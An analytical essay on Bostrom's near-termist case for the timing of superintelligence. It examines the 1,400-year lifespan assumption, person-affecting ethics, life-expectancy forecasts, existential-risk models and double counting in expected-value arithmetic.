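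The answer changes if existing people might survive that long. Bostrom argues that a breakthrough in life extension or a sudden acceleration of technology could come within a natural lifetime. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he argues, nobody should be confident enough to put the chance below about 1%. The survivors might live for billions of subjective years. If they live for one billion, a 1% chance adds ten million expected years per person, which is 250,000 times the ordinary 40.

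This only works if extra resources and time keep making people better off. Bostrom admits they may not, since Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than people with far less money. But he thinks advanced technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no clear reason why their value must fall off sharply.

Both halves of the argument use the same moral view. Changing one forecast turns existential risk from one of several serious problems into one whose stakes are far larger than the rest. A 1% chance of 1,400 years raises the average from 40 to only 53.6 years, so the 2026 figure supports the argument only if the medicine is reasonably likely. The 2003 version supports it even if the medicine is very unlikely, because a tiny probability of a vast benefit outweighs nearly everything else. Many people distrust longtermism because it relies on this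 kind of multiplication, and the argument here uses it without counting future people.

Shulman used a similar argument in a 2019 blog post to challenge the philosopher Michael Plant, who had defended focusing on the short term by appealing to a necessitarian view, which counts only those who will exist whatever we do. Almost anything we do slightly changes when people meet and conceive children, so within a few generations it changes who gets born. A necessitarian can therefore ignore almost everyone in the distant future. For Plant, this left mainly long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs but not chickens.

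Shulman disputes Plant's factual assumptions rather than his moral view. If existing people could live for an extremely long time, they could use much of the time and energy that longtermists imagine future generations using. He concludes that a significant chance of radical life extension within the lifetimes of many people now alive makes the long term orders of magnitude more important, even on a view like Plant's. He also considers distant aliens. Nothing we do today can reach a civilization 50,000 light-years away for 50,000 years, so everyone who lives there before then will exist whatever we choose. If they live long enough to meet ships or signals from Earth, a necessitarian has a reason to care how our civilization develops in the meantime, though our own descendants would matter only as a means of helping the aliens.

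These arguments support the reply in that Bostrom and Shulman get enormous stakes without giving any value to the creation of new people. But they also support the charge, because Shulman's point is that a person-affecting view doesn't keep its holder's attention on the near term. Someone who adopted such a view to keep guesses about the far future from governing her decisions would have to make those guesses anyway. An early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* suggests as much in a footnote, which says that if we were going to live until the Earth became uninhabitable, it would presumably be rational to pay far more attention to the very long-run future than we do now. The longevity assumption amounts to predicting a less extreme version of this scenario.

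### Are 1,400-year lives a mundane consideration?

To keep out exotic assumptions, Bostrom limits his 2026 paper to "mundane" considerations, which most educated modern people would understand and not regard as outlandish. He calls everything else "arcane", including simulation theory, aliens, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status. The mundane considerations include lives of 1,400 years.

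Radically extended lifespans qualify because the definition includes the proviso "given the postulated technological advances". Once a reader grants superintelligence and rejuvenation medicine, the rest is ordinary actuarial work. But most people would find the medicine outlandish. Several commenters on Bostrom's post said that the general public shows little interest in living for centuries, and one thought that many people would find it repellent. The definition sorts considerations by how familiar they would seem once we had the technology, regardless of how likely the technology is.

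It is also hard to say where the proviso stops. If we postulate mind uploading as well, equally simple arithmetic gives lives of a million years. One commenter called the 1,400-year figure roughly arbitrary and pointed out that a million or a billion years would make immediate launch the best policy in all but the extreme cases. Bostrom can fairly answer that he chose the lower number out of caution, but he was cautious about how long people would live if the medicine works, not about whether it works. Another commenter objected that fates worse than death are "hardly arcane", since they occur every day, and that a technology able to cure every disease could also inflict far worse suffering than is possible now.

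The word "mundane" doesn't separate the near-termist case from longtermism either. In the same discussion, Bostrom described his earlier papers on existential risk, including "Astronomical Waste", as mostly working from a mundane impersonal perspective. That description fits at least some longtermist arguments reasonably well. A future in which ten billion people per century live ordinary lives on Earth is much more familiar than one populated by people over a thousand years old.

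Some commenters thought Bostrom should have been more open about how much depends on his assumptions. One said a reasonable paper would have put its central assumptions up front, and Bostrom asked whether they could be more up front than in the title. The subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and he states a person-affecting stance in the abstract. The commenter replied that considerations for existing people are not the same as a person-affecting view, because existing people care about the future of humanity.

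Bostrom states his moral assumption prominently, and he said in the discussion that he would not endorse it as a complete view. He gives much less prominence to longevity. The abstract mentions safety progress, discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns, but not the 1,400-year lifespan, which first appears with the simple model. Most of the later models vary the level of risk, the pace of safety work and the discount rate but keep the lifespan fixed. One commenter asked why a paper with eight scenarios for AI development and safety progress gave no probability that medicine would greatly extend lives without superintelligence. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a linkpost, states in a footnote the assumption that aligned superintelligence could quickly deliver biological immortality, but then treats it as fact.

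Future people can also enter the near-termist case through the preferences of living people, such as a woman's hope that her grandchildren will flourish. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and reported that the results were very sensitive to the change. Future people therefore enter the near-termist calculation unless it measures benefits to living people only in years and quality of life.

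### Whose year of life in 2500 should count?

Suppose two people are alive in 2500, a woman born in 2000 and a man born in 2450. Both are healthy and enjoy the year equally. The near-termist calculation counts her year but not his. The difficulty of predicting the year 2500 can't explain the difference, since it is the same for both. If anything, her year is less certain, because it requires medicine that can keep one person alive for five centuries.

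A defender would reply that if an AI catastrophe happens in 2030, the woman loses 470 years of life she would otherwise have had, while the man never exists and so, on a person-affecting view, loses nothing. In the Forum discussion *Common sense cases where hypothetical future people matter*, one contributor suggests that people who hold such views have decided that altruism means benefiting people who exist or are sure to exist. They may have no complete theory of what is best for new people because they don't consider that question the priority.

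This is a principled reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't justify counting only people alive today. A child conceived next year will also be alive in 2030, and she would lose just as much in a catastrophe as a child born this morning. At ordinary lifespans, a calculation that counts only people alive now leaves out around 70 years of her life. With the longevity assumption, it leaves out about 1,400 years of her life but counts all 1,400 for the child born this morning. Necessitarians avoid some of this gap, and a near-termist who leaves out future people only to get a conservative estimate can accept it.

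It is also unclear how much a person alive today has at stake in her own life 500 years from now. By then she may have forgotten nearly everyone she knows today and have entirely different aims. If our special interest in our own future depends on our memories, character and plans, that interest may fade over the centuries. In that case, the person she is in 2500 would be almost as much a stranger to her present self as someone born in 2450.

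Lewis argues in *How much life does a man need?* for weights that favour new people, on the grounds that a year of life does more good as part of a new life than as an addition to a life already worth living. He relies on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. He judges how well off people are by their whole lives, so a person who has already had 80 good years has less claim to another year than someone who has had none. He also thinks it makes no moral difference which people exist.

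Suppose we value each life by the square root of its length in good years. One life of 1,400 years scores about 37. The same 1,400 years split into 80-year lives score about 157 in total, more than four times as much. Lewis adds that the universe can support only a finite amount of life, so longer lives leave room for fewer people. He concludes that life extension is immoral, and that the ideal lifespan may be shorter than our natural one.

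Near-termists will reject Lewis's starting point because he counts people who would otherwise never exist. He defends it by showing how a strict person-affecting view can lead to a contradiction. Suppose Alice lives alone with a well-being of 10. Raising her to 11 while adding Bob at 1 is better for her. Moving both to 7 is better again, since it raises the total and helps the worse-off person. But Alice now has 7 instead of her original 10, so this last world is worse than the first, and the ranking is circular. Lewis acknowledges that impersonal views, on which it doesn't matter who exists, also have counterintuitive results.

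Lewis's argument applies to the choice of a 1,400-year lifespan as the measure of what is at stake. If he is right, a new person's first century should take priority over a living person's thirteenth, but the calculation includes only the latter. His argument gives no reason to let an AI catastrophe happen, since extinction would both end existing lives and prevent new ones.

### The fission problem

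The person-affecting case for treating the woman and the man differently assumes that we can always tell an existing person from a new one. Thornley questions this in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, using a thought experiment based on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her consciousness continues without a break in each. If Anna doesn't split, her life has a well-being of 80. If she does, she has 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty then have 100 each.

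If Lefty and Righty are new people, their well-being gives Anna no reason to split, and strict person-affecting views require her to settle for 80. Yet splitting seems better for her. If only Lefty survived the operation, she would gain a long and happy continuation of her life, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could turn that into a loss. If neither is a new person, the view has to count both in full, and it has the same problems as the total view. For example, given enough copies, it favours splitting every happy person into a crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living.

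Giving Lefty and Righty half weight each doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Anna would have 10 before the split and Lefty and Righty would have 60 each afterwards. With half weights the total is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so the split counts as worse than the unsplit life, which has 80. Thornley argues that the split is better for Anna. He compares it with a split that gives Lefty 90 and Righty 10. Anna and Lefty together would then have 100, which beats 80, and Righty's existence does Anna no harm. Giving Lefty and Righty 60 each is better still, because it is more equal and has a higher total.

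Thornley also imagines that people reproduce a little like amoebae. Everyone splits in two after 70 years. One of the two soon dies, and the other lives for 70 years before splitting again. Over a billion years this produces 10^17 good stretches of life. If people who result from a split don't count as new, a person-affecting view that adds up well-being would require the present generation to give up nearly all its happiness for a tiny chance of securing that future. Thornley puts the threshold for that chance at 8 in 10 million, although dividing 8 billion present lives by 10^17 gives 8 in 100 million. People often object to longtermism because it makes this kind of demand.

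A 1,400-year life is twenty 70-year stretches in a row, and nobody splits, so there is no puzzle about who lives them. A near-termist can use Bostrom's figure without solving the fission problem. But some of the trouble comes from adding up very large totals, which can happen within one life. Thornley mentions in a footnote that a long enough life of barely positive quality can count as better than a shorter, wonderful one. If 80 years at a level of 100 contain 8,000 units of well-being, 1,400 years at a level of 6 contain 8,400. He thinks person-affecting and impersonal views are similarly vulnerable to this result, which depends on how they add up the moments of a life.

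Uploading would make fission, the splitting of one person into several, a practical question, because software is easy to copy. Shulman notes in a blog post that if copies of an existing person count as continuations of her, the number of people a person-affecting view must count could grow without limit, and all the usual arguments for longtermism could apply again. Little changes if splitting amounts to death. Bostrom keeps this problem out of his calculation by classing digital minds as arcane, but an advocate who wants a number much larger than 1,400 may have to address it.

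### Two meanings of "speculative"

Critics who call longtermism speculative may mean that its moral claims are contested or that its forecasts are uncertain. Wilkinson draws a similar distinction in *How to neglect the long term*. Some people would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people, while others reject it because they think we have no such ways. Wilkinson argues that rejecting it on moral grounds creates severe theoretical problems, which he suspects are worse than those of accepting it, and that an appeal to the facts is more promising.

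If he is right, counting only living people answers the weaker reason for rejecting longtermism but not the stronger one. Someone who thinks we have no duty to create happy people can consistently use the longevity assumption if they expect AI to transform medicine soon. The assumption remains inconsistent with the views of someone who cares about future generations but doesn't trust forecasts beyond the next few decades, even when the calculation covers only people alive today.

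She could also accept part of the assumption. Suppose she grants that the medicine will arrive soon but doesn't count any year more than two centuries away. The average person then has about 186 years that count, and the factor falls from 35 to a little under 5. Longtermist estimates shrink much more under the same rule, because nearly all the people included in them would live more than two centuries from now.

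The two kinds of doubt also differ in whether experiments can help resolve them. No experiment can show whether it is good to create happy people, but scientists can test whether a treatment makes old animals young again, and in time whether it does the same for humans. Evidence over the next few decades could therefore make radical life extension look much more or less likely. We would learn much less from it about whether a society of people over 500 years old would remain stable.

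## How likely is it that AI will let people alive today live for centuries?

We have to estimate p, the probability that people now alive get radical life extension if there is no AI catastrophe, and this is easier if we break it into four steps. AI has to become capable enough to transform biology, ageing has to prove treatable, the treatments have to arrive before today's people die, and most of those people have to get them. If we estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeed, p is the product of the four. If each probability is 90%, p is about 66%, and if each is 70%, p is about 24%.

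Even if p were 100%, people would not necessarily live an average of 1,400 years, because that figure ignores risks to civilization. Including a fairly common estimate of those risks reduces it by three-quarters.

### Will AI become capable enough?

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developers can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought such a system could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

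According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei said in January 2026 that he believes we will face this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. He says the exponential progress of the past decade is not certain to continue, but if it does, he expects AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Amodei has a commercial interest in these forecasts, and he concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits.

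### Does the power to kill everyone imply the power to cure ageing?

The case for the longevity assumption doesn't depend on Amodei's dates being right. AI safety work prevents a catastrophe only in futures where AI becomes able to cause one, so we should estimate p, the probability of radical life extension if there is no catastrophe, for those futures alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes that capable, and that p is 40% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Across all futures without a catastrophe, p is then about 20%, but we should use 40% to value safety work. A critic who lowers p because AI progress might stall counts that doubt twice, since it already lowers x, the probability of AI catastrophe.

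This consistency reply addresses most of the first step but less of the other three, because killing may be much easier than curing. An engineered virus spreads by itself, while a treatment for ageing has to keep working for centuries in billions of different bodies without harming them.

Amodei lists five things that can limit even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some problems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. The human constraints include legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. A hostile AI would ignore those constraints, so it could kill everyone long before an equally capable but well-behaved AI had finished testing a cure.

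How we avoid the catastrophe also affects p. Doctors can use a powerful AI that engineers have made safe, but if governments stop anyone from building one, the survivors lose the technology that might have extended their lives. In that case, p falls back towards the 2% in the example.

### What trends in life expectancy show

The most prominent sceptics are S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), and his colleagues. Their 2024 paper, *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*, covers the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Live Science's *Life expectancy is increasing at a slower rate this century*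 reports that girls born recently in the places studied have a 5.1% chance of reaching 100, and boys 1.8%. For children born in 2019, the chances were highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8% for girls and 4.4% for boys.

The gains are slowing partly because each extra year now requires a large fall in death rates. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) gives two examples from the study. Where men live to 82 on average, raising that to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in mortality at every age. Where women live to 88, one more year would take a 20.3% cut. If every further year for men required another 9.5% cut, adding 20 years, as AI does in the modest case in Bostrom's paper, would require an 86% cut in mortality at every age.

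Olshansky and his colleagues think it would be optimistic to expect 15% of women and 5% of men in any generation to reach 100 in most countries this century. They allow one exception, drugs that slow ageing itself, which could break the limit. Olshansky calls it "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and recommends more research on the biology of ageing. The study is therefore strong evidence that better treatment of individual diseases won't radically extend life, but much weaker evidence that medicine targeting ageing won't.

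The researchers calculated how long Japanese women would live if radical life extension had happened. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that about one in five would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150, results Olshansky hoped readers would find ridiculous. Bostrom's average lifespan of 1,400 years requires far more, since about 90% of people would reach 150 at the constant risk of death he assumes.

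Most studies of this kind use period life expectancy, which combines the death rates at every age in a single calendar year, although no one lives through all those rates at once. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in a given year. It is the better guide to how long people alive today will live, but researchers have to forecast the deaths that haven't happened yet. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six methods to forecast these deaths for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

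In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that pace had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Under all six forecasting methods, the rise slows by 37% to 52%, to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, and average lifespan stays below 100 for every birth year through 2000. In Switzerland, the country the researchers examined by age group, more than half of the slowdown came from smaller improvements in survival among children under five. So few young children now die that preventing more of these deaths would add little to life expectancy, and no future treatment for old age can change that.

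Forecasts like these have been too pessimistic before. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already known, and some methods underestimated how long they lived. Errors of that size would explain between 13% and 79% of the gap between the forecasts for the leading countries and the old trend. The slowdown is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The researchers also warn that medical breakthroughs could make actual lifespans differ greatly from the forecast.

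Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) partly answer the sceptics in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. They followed 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people, from 1992 to 2019. Average gains in life expectancy roughly halved over the period, to 55 days a year for men and 35 for women. But in the regions with the highest life expectancy, gains held fairly steady at about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Those regions show no sign yet of having reached a biological limit.

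This dispute has little bearing on whether people will live for centuries. Even at the old pace of 0.46 years per birth year, life expectancy would take nearly 2,900 years to climb from 85 to 1,400. Both sides describe a world in which people still age, so their findings help estimate B, the average remaining lifespan without radical life extension. To reach L, AI would have to change how people age, and we can't estimate how likely that is by extrapolating past trends.

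### Can medicine stop or reverse ageing?

The most encouraging evidence comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, a 2025 essay, describes three ways to extend animals' lives. Silencing a single gene involved in insulin signalling can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Researchers have also extended animals' lives by clearing out senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and send inflammatory signals to nearby cells. Epigenetic reprogramming, which resets an adult cell towards an earlier stage of development, has extended the remaining lifespan of old animals.

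These experiments show that the rate of ageing can be changed, but they are still a long way from what L requires. Doubling a lifespan is different from stopping mortality from rising with age, and a treatment that works in a worm may do little in a person. If a treatment doubled the human lifespan to around 160, the average person alive today would have about 130 years left, a little over three times B.

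There is also no sign so far in humans that maximum lifespan can increase. Average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The longest verified life is still Jeanne Calment's, at 122 years. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include an expert in cancer cell biology, finds none of the prominent proposals for open-ended lifespans convincing, including cellular reprogramming. It argues that the body's systems are so interdependent that slowing ageing without serious side effects would be exceedingly hard.

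Their objection is about how hard the problem is for human researchers, but the optimists' case depends on AI being better at such problems. Amodei argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers.

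He gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Successful projects often start small, so money doesn't seem to be the main limit. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

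Amodei therefore predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of getting 100 years' worth in a single year. Lockwood, who published notes on the essay, shares his scepticism about the single year and finds the argument from repeated discoverers "powerfully compelling".

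The prediction is about scientific progress, and lifespans may not keep pace with it. Olshansky notes that medical advances have come at "breakneck speed" in recent decades while adding less and less to longevity. A patient who survives a heart attack at 85 may die of cancer or dementia a few years later. An AI that sped up this kind of medicine tenfold would reach the same diminishing returns sooner. Amodei's argument therefore supports a forecast of radical life extension only if some of the extra discoveries lead to treatments for ageing itself.

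### From a lifespan of 150 to 1,400 years

Amodei has also argued that because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, it would be "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century to double it again to 150 (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). At Davos in January 2025, he said that if doubling the lifespan would normally take 100 years, AI might achieve it in five to ten (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*).

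The comparison with the twentieth century is weak. Much of that century's gain in life expectancy came from saving children. In Switzerland, nearly half of the rise in cohort life expectancy for people born between 1900 and 1938 came from lower mortality before the age of five. Saving a baby can add 80 years to a life, far more than curing an 85-year-old's cancer. Also, 100 years of progress at recent rates would not come close to doubling the human lifespan. At the pace Andrade and colleagues forecast, a century would add 22 to 29 years. If AI only compressed that century of progress into a decade, the result would be close to Bostrom's modest case.

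If Amodei is right about a lifespan of 150, the average person alive today, who is a little over 30, would have about 120 years left. That is three times B, compared with 35 times at L. Reaching 1,400 would require each treatment to keep people alive long enough for the next one. Amodei suggests that a lifespan of 150 might give most people now alive enough time to reach the point where they can live as long as they want, but he adds that there is no guarantee this is biologically possible.

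People alive today might live for centuries if life extension reaches escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy rises by more than a year for every year that passes. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the researcher Aubrey de Grey discusses a disagreement between the biologist David Sinclair and Leon Kass, a bioethicist worried about life extension. Sinclair expected biomedicine to extend human lifespan only modestly, perhaps by 30%. Kass replied that modest success in science encourages people to continue and often takes them far beyond what they expected. De Grey agreed with Kass on this point.

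If people can reach escape velocity, p doesn't depend on the first treatments adding centuries of life. A 70-year-old with 15 years left might receive a treatment that adds 20 years, and then have 35 years to wait for a better one. But progress would have to speed up a great deal. In the longest-lived regions of Europe, life expectancy at birth rises by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. To rise by a year every year, it would have to increase roughly five times as fast for men and eight times as fast for women. That pace would also be hard to keep up, because the first treatments would probably repair the easiest forms of damage and leave the harder ones for later.

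### Would the treatments arrive in time?

About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's count, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If rejuvenation medicine arrives in ten years, about 8% of the people alive now will have died by then. In the simple model with equal numbers of people at every age up to 80, half of today's population would die during a 40-year delay.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Amodei notes that animal experiments take months or more and human trials often take years, or decades when researchers need to study long-term outcomes. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person still has to wait for cells to grow. It might eventually reduce some of these delays, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish or by designing better trials.

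A trial of true rejuvenation could show a large drop in deaths within a year. Suppose 2% of untreated 70-year-olds die each year, and a trial puts 10,000 people in each group. In the first year, about 200 of the untreated people would die, compared with only about 7 of the treated people if the treatment gave them the death rate of healthy young adults. Smaller effects would take much longer to detect. One year of data also would not show whether the benefit lasts for 20 years, let alone for centuries, or whether the treatment causes cancer later.

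Bostrom accepts that these delays apply just before superintelligence. He argues that AI systems close to that level are unlikely to reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments must pass extensive trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. In his models, however, mortality falls to its new low level as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched. He also assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year until mortality falls. If the fall came ten years after the launch, the average of 1,400 remaining years would drop to about 1,100. Real death rates are lower than 2.5%, so a ten-year wait would probably reduce the average by less, but the assumption of instant rejuvenation is still too favourable.

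The wait for a treatment matters much more for older people. A healthy 20-year-old will probably still be alive in 40 years, but an 85-year-old probably won't live another ten, so the longevity assumption is very likely false for her even if AI does eventually cure ageing.

### Would most people get them?

The worldwide average would be 1,400 years only if nearly everybody got the treatments. If only 15% did, it would be 244 years. Cheap and effective medicine often fails to reach the people who need it, which is why GiveWell's charities can still save a life for a few thousand dollars with bednets and vitamin supplements. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest.

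Access is uneven within rich countries too. In the 1990s, the tenth of European regions with the lowest life expectancy were catching up, with men there gaining 129 days a year compared with 90 in the top tenth. By the 2010s they were falling further behind, with men gaining 59 days a year compared with 77 in the top tenth. Bonnet and colleagues also cite research showing that mortality has generally fallen faster among people with more education and higher social status.

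Several factors favor wider access to rejuvenation medicine. Everyone ages, so the market would include every adult on Earth. Governments would save much of what they now spend on care for the old. If powerful AI also makes the world much richer, poor countries could afford far more medicine than they can now. People only need the treatment to reach them before they die, so a child in Malawi might still benefit if it took 50 years to arrive, although her grandmother would not.

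If the medicine reaches some people but not others, we can treat p as a share of today's population. If there is an 80% chance that AI will make ageing reversible, 90% of people live to see this and 90% of those get treatment, p is about 65%. If the three figures are instead 5%, 50% and 50%, p is a little over 1%. These numbers are only illustrations, and both sets leave out the first step, as the consistency reply recommends. Most of the difference comes from whether AI can make ageing reversible, and no experiment on people has yet come close to settling that.

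### Would civilization stay safe for centuries?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much risks to civilization matter over the long run. He presents a Simple Model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and that every such catastrophe is an extinction.

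Humanity then has a probability of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving this one and the next, and so on. Adding up the value of the centuries it can expect gives:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Thorstad chose 20% to represent what he calls existential risk pessimism. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six, participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median of 19% for extinction by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance of civilizational collapse by then.

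Thorstad aims the model at longtermists who believe that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, r, raises the chance of survival by f × r. Surviving the century is worth v / r, which includes the value of this century, v, and the expected value of the centuries after it. Multiplying the two gives a benefit of f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Removing half of this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity probably won't last long afterwards.

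The same risk shortens the lives of people who no longer age. A 20% risk per century is about 0.223% a year. Adding this to the individual mortality hazard of 0.071% a year behind Bostrom's 1,400 years gives a new average:

1 / (0.00223 + 0.00071) ≈ 340 years

| Risk to civilization if AI catastrophe is avoided | Average remaining years | Multiple of B | Value of humanity's future, in centuries |
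|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 35 | No limit |
| 0.1% per century | 1,380 | 35 | 999 |
| 1% per century | 1,230 | 31 | 99 |
| 7.4% per century | 670 | 17 | 12.5 |
| 20% per century | 340 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 50% per century | 130 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 920 | 23 | 641 |

The table keeps B at 40, though a 20% risk per century would lower it slightly, to about 37. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 20% divides the value of humanity's future by 250 but a living person's remaining years by only four. The risk also limits the gain from extending lives. At 20% per century, even people who could never die of anything else would live only about 450 years on average. Mind uploading and backup copies could not raise the average above that unless they also helped people survive the collapse of civilization.

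The 20% figure is probably too high here, because pessimists' estimates include the risk from AI, which the calculation already counts in x. We should therefore exclude that risk when we ask what happens after humanity avoids an AI catastrophe. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of Ord's one-in-six risk this century. If the risks are independent, removing AI leaves about 7.4% per century, which gives an average of about 670 years. Some risk from AI would presumably return in later centuries, as people built new systems.

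Other considerations lower the average. Thorstad cites Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second far worse because it also prevents all future generations. Someone who counts only the people now alive has to treat the two wars as almost equally bad. She should therefore add to existential risk the risk of disasters that would kill most people without ending humanity. The total could be higher than any estimate of existential risk. A collapse might also destroy the factories and clinics that supply the treatments, and the survivors would then start to age again.

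The last row of the table reflects what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will become low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. He thinks longtermists who believe in high risk need this hypothesis, and that it helps their case only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. A later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, considers removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk per century is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. The benefit is 16 centuries of human life according to its table and formula, though the text says 160. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the benefit falls to 0.4 of a century. Living people's lifespans depend less on how long the danger lasts. With five centuries of danger instead of two, they would still average about 580 years.

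Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. Pessimists think existential risk is high because people have developed destructive technologies and will develop more powerful ones. Some pessimists hope humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds them vague about how that would happen or why it would cut risk so sharply. He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that countries tend to leave such spending to others, and that safety technology can create new dangers. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

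Longer lives would strengthen Aschenbrenner's argument somewhat. Thorstad doubts that voters will make large sacrifices for people in the far future, but voters who expected to be alive in 2800 would be protecting themselves. Each country would still have a reason to leave those sacrifices to others.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils. This possibility is the most important one for the longevity assumption, because the people who live for centuries do so in futures where powerful AI has gone well. Bostrom argues that aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. If it did this well enough to reduce the risk to 1% per century, L would be about 1,230 years, close to his original figure. But AI would have to both cure ageing, which is a problem in biology, and keep the peace, which depends on whether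 governments and their rivals accept its advice. They might ignore good advice even if they all had access to it.

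## When does the arithmetic count the benefits of success twice?

Counting centuries of extra life among the losses from an AI catastrophe is not in itself double counting. A man who dies during a heart operation loses the years he would have lived if it had succeeded, and a better surgeon gives him a better chance of living them. These are two descriptions of one benefit, and the arithmetic goes wrong if someone adds them together or measures gains and losses from different starting points.

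Suppose AI is coming whatever a donor does, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Assume for now that if there is no catastrophe, radical life extension is certain and gives each person 1,400 years. Each person can then expect 0.90 × 1,400 = 1,260 years. If safety research lowers the risk to 9%, the figure rises to 0.91 × 1,400 = 1,274. The research therefore adds 14 expected years per person. We can describe those years as a better chance of a long life or as a smaller chance of losing one, but adding the two together to get 28 would count the same benefit twice. The donor also can't claim the 1,260 years, because people could expect those without her.

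The same long lives can count in two separate decisions without being counted twice. Without AI, each person has 40 years left. Building AI with a 10% risk adds 1,220 years, and the safety research adds another 14. Together they add 1,234 years, raising the total from 40 to 1,274.

Benefits can be counted twice when two groups claim credit for the same years. An AI company could claim 1,234 years for building AI with a 9% risk, since without the company there would be no AI. A charity could claim 14 of those years for the research that lowered the risk from 10% to 9%. Each claim is reasonable alone, but adding them gives 1,248 years and counts 14 of them twice.

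### Mixed baselines

If the choice is between building AI and never building it, the baseline we compare outcomes with is an ordinary life with 40 years left. Success then adds 1,360 years and a catastrophe takes away 40. Bostrom makes this comparison in his simplest model, where launching superintelligent AI now raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. Here x is the risk of catastrophe, and the condition holds for any risk below about 97%.

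The arithmetic counts the benefits of success twice if it puts the loss from a catastrophe at 1,400 years, the lifespan people would have had if AI had gone well, while measuring the gain from success against an ordinary lifespan.

| Method | Success (90%) | Catastrophe (10%) | Expected gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare both outcomes with never building AI | +1,360 | −40 | 1,220 |
| Mix the baselines | +1,360 | −1,400 | 1,084 |

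The two methods differ only in what they charge for a catastrophe, so the gap between them is:

x × L − x × B = x × (L − B) = 0.10 × 1,360 = 136

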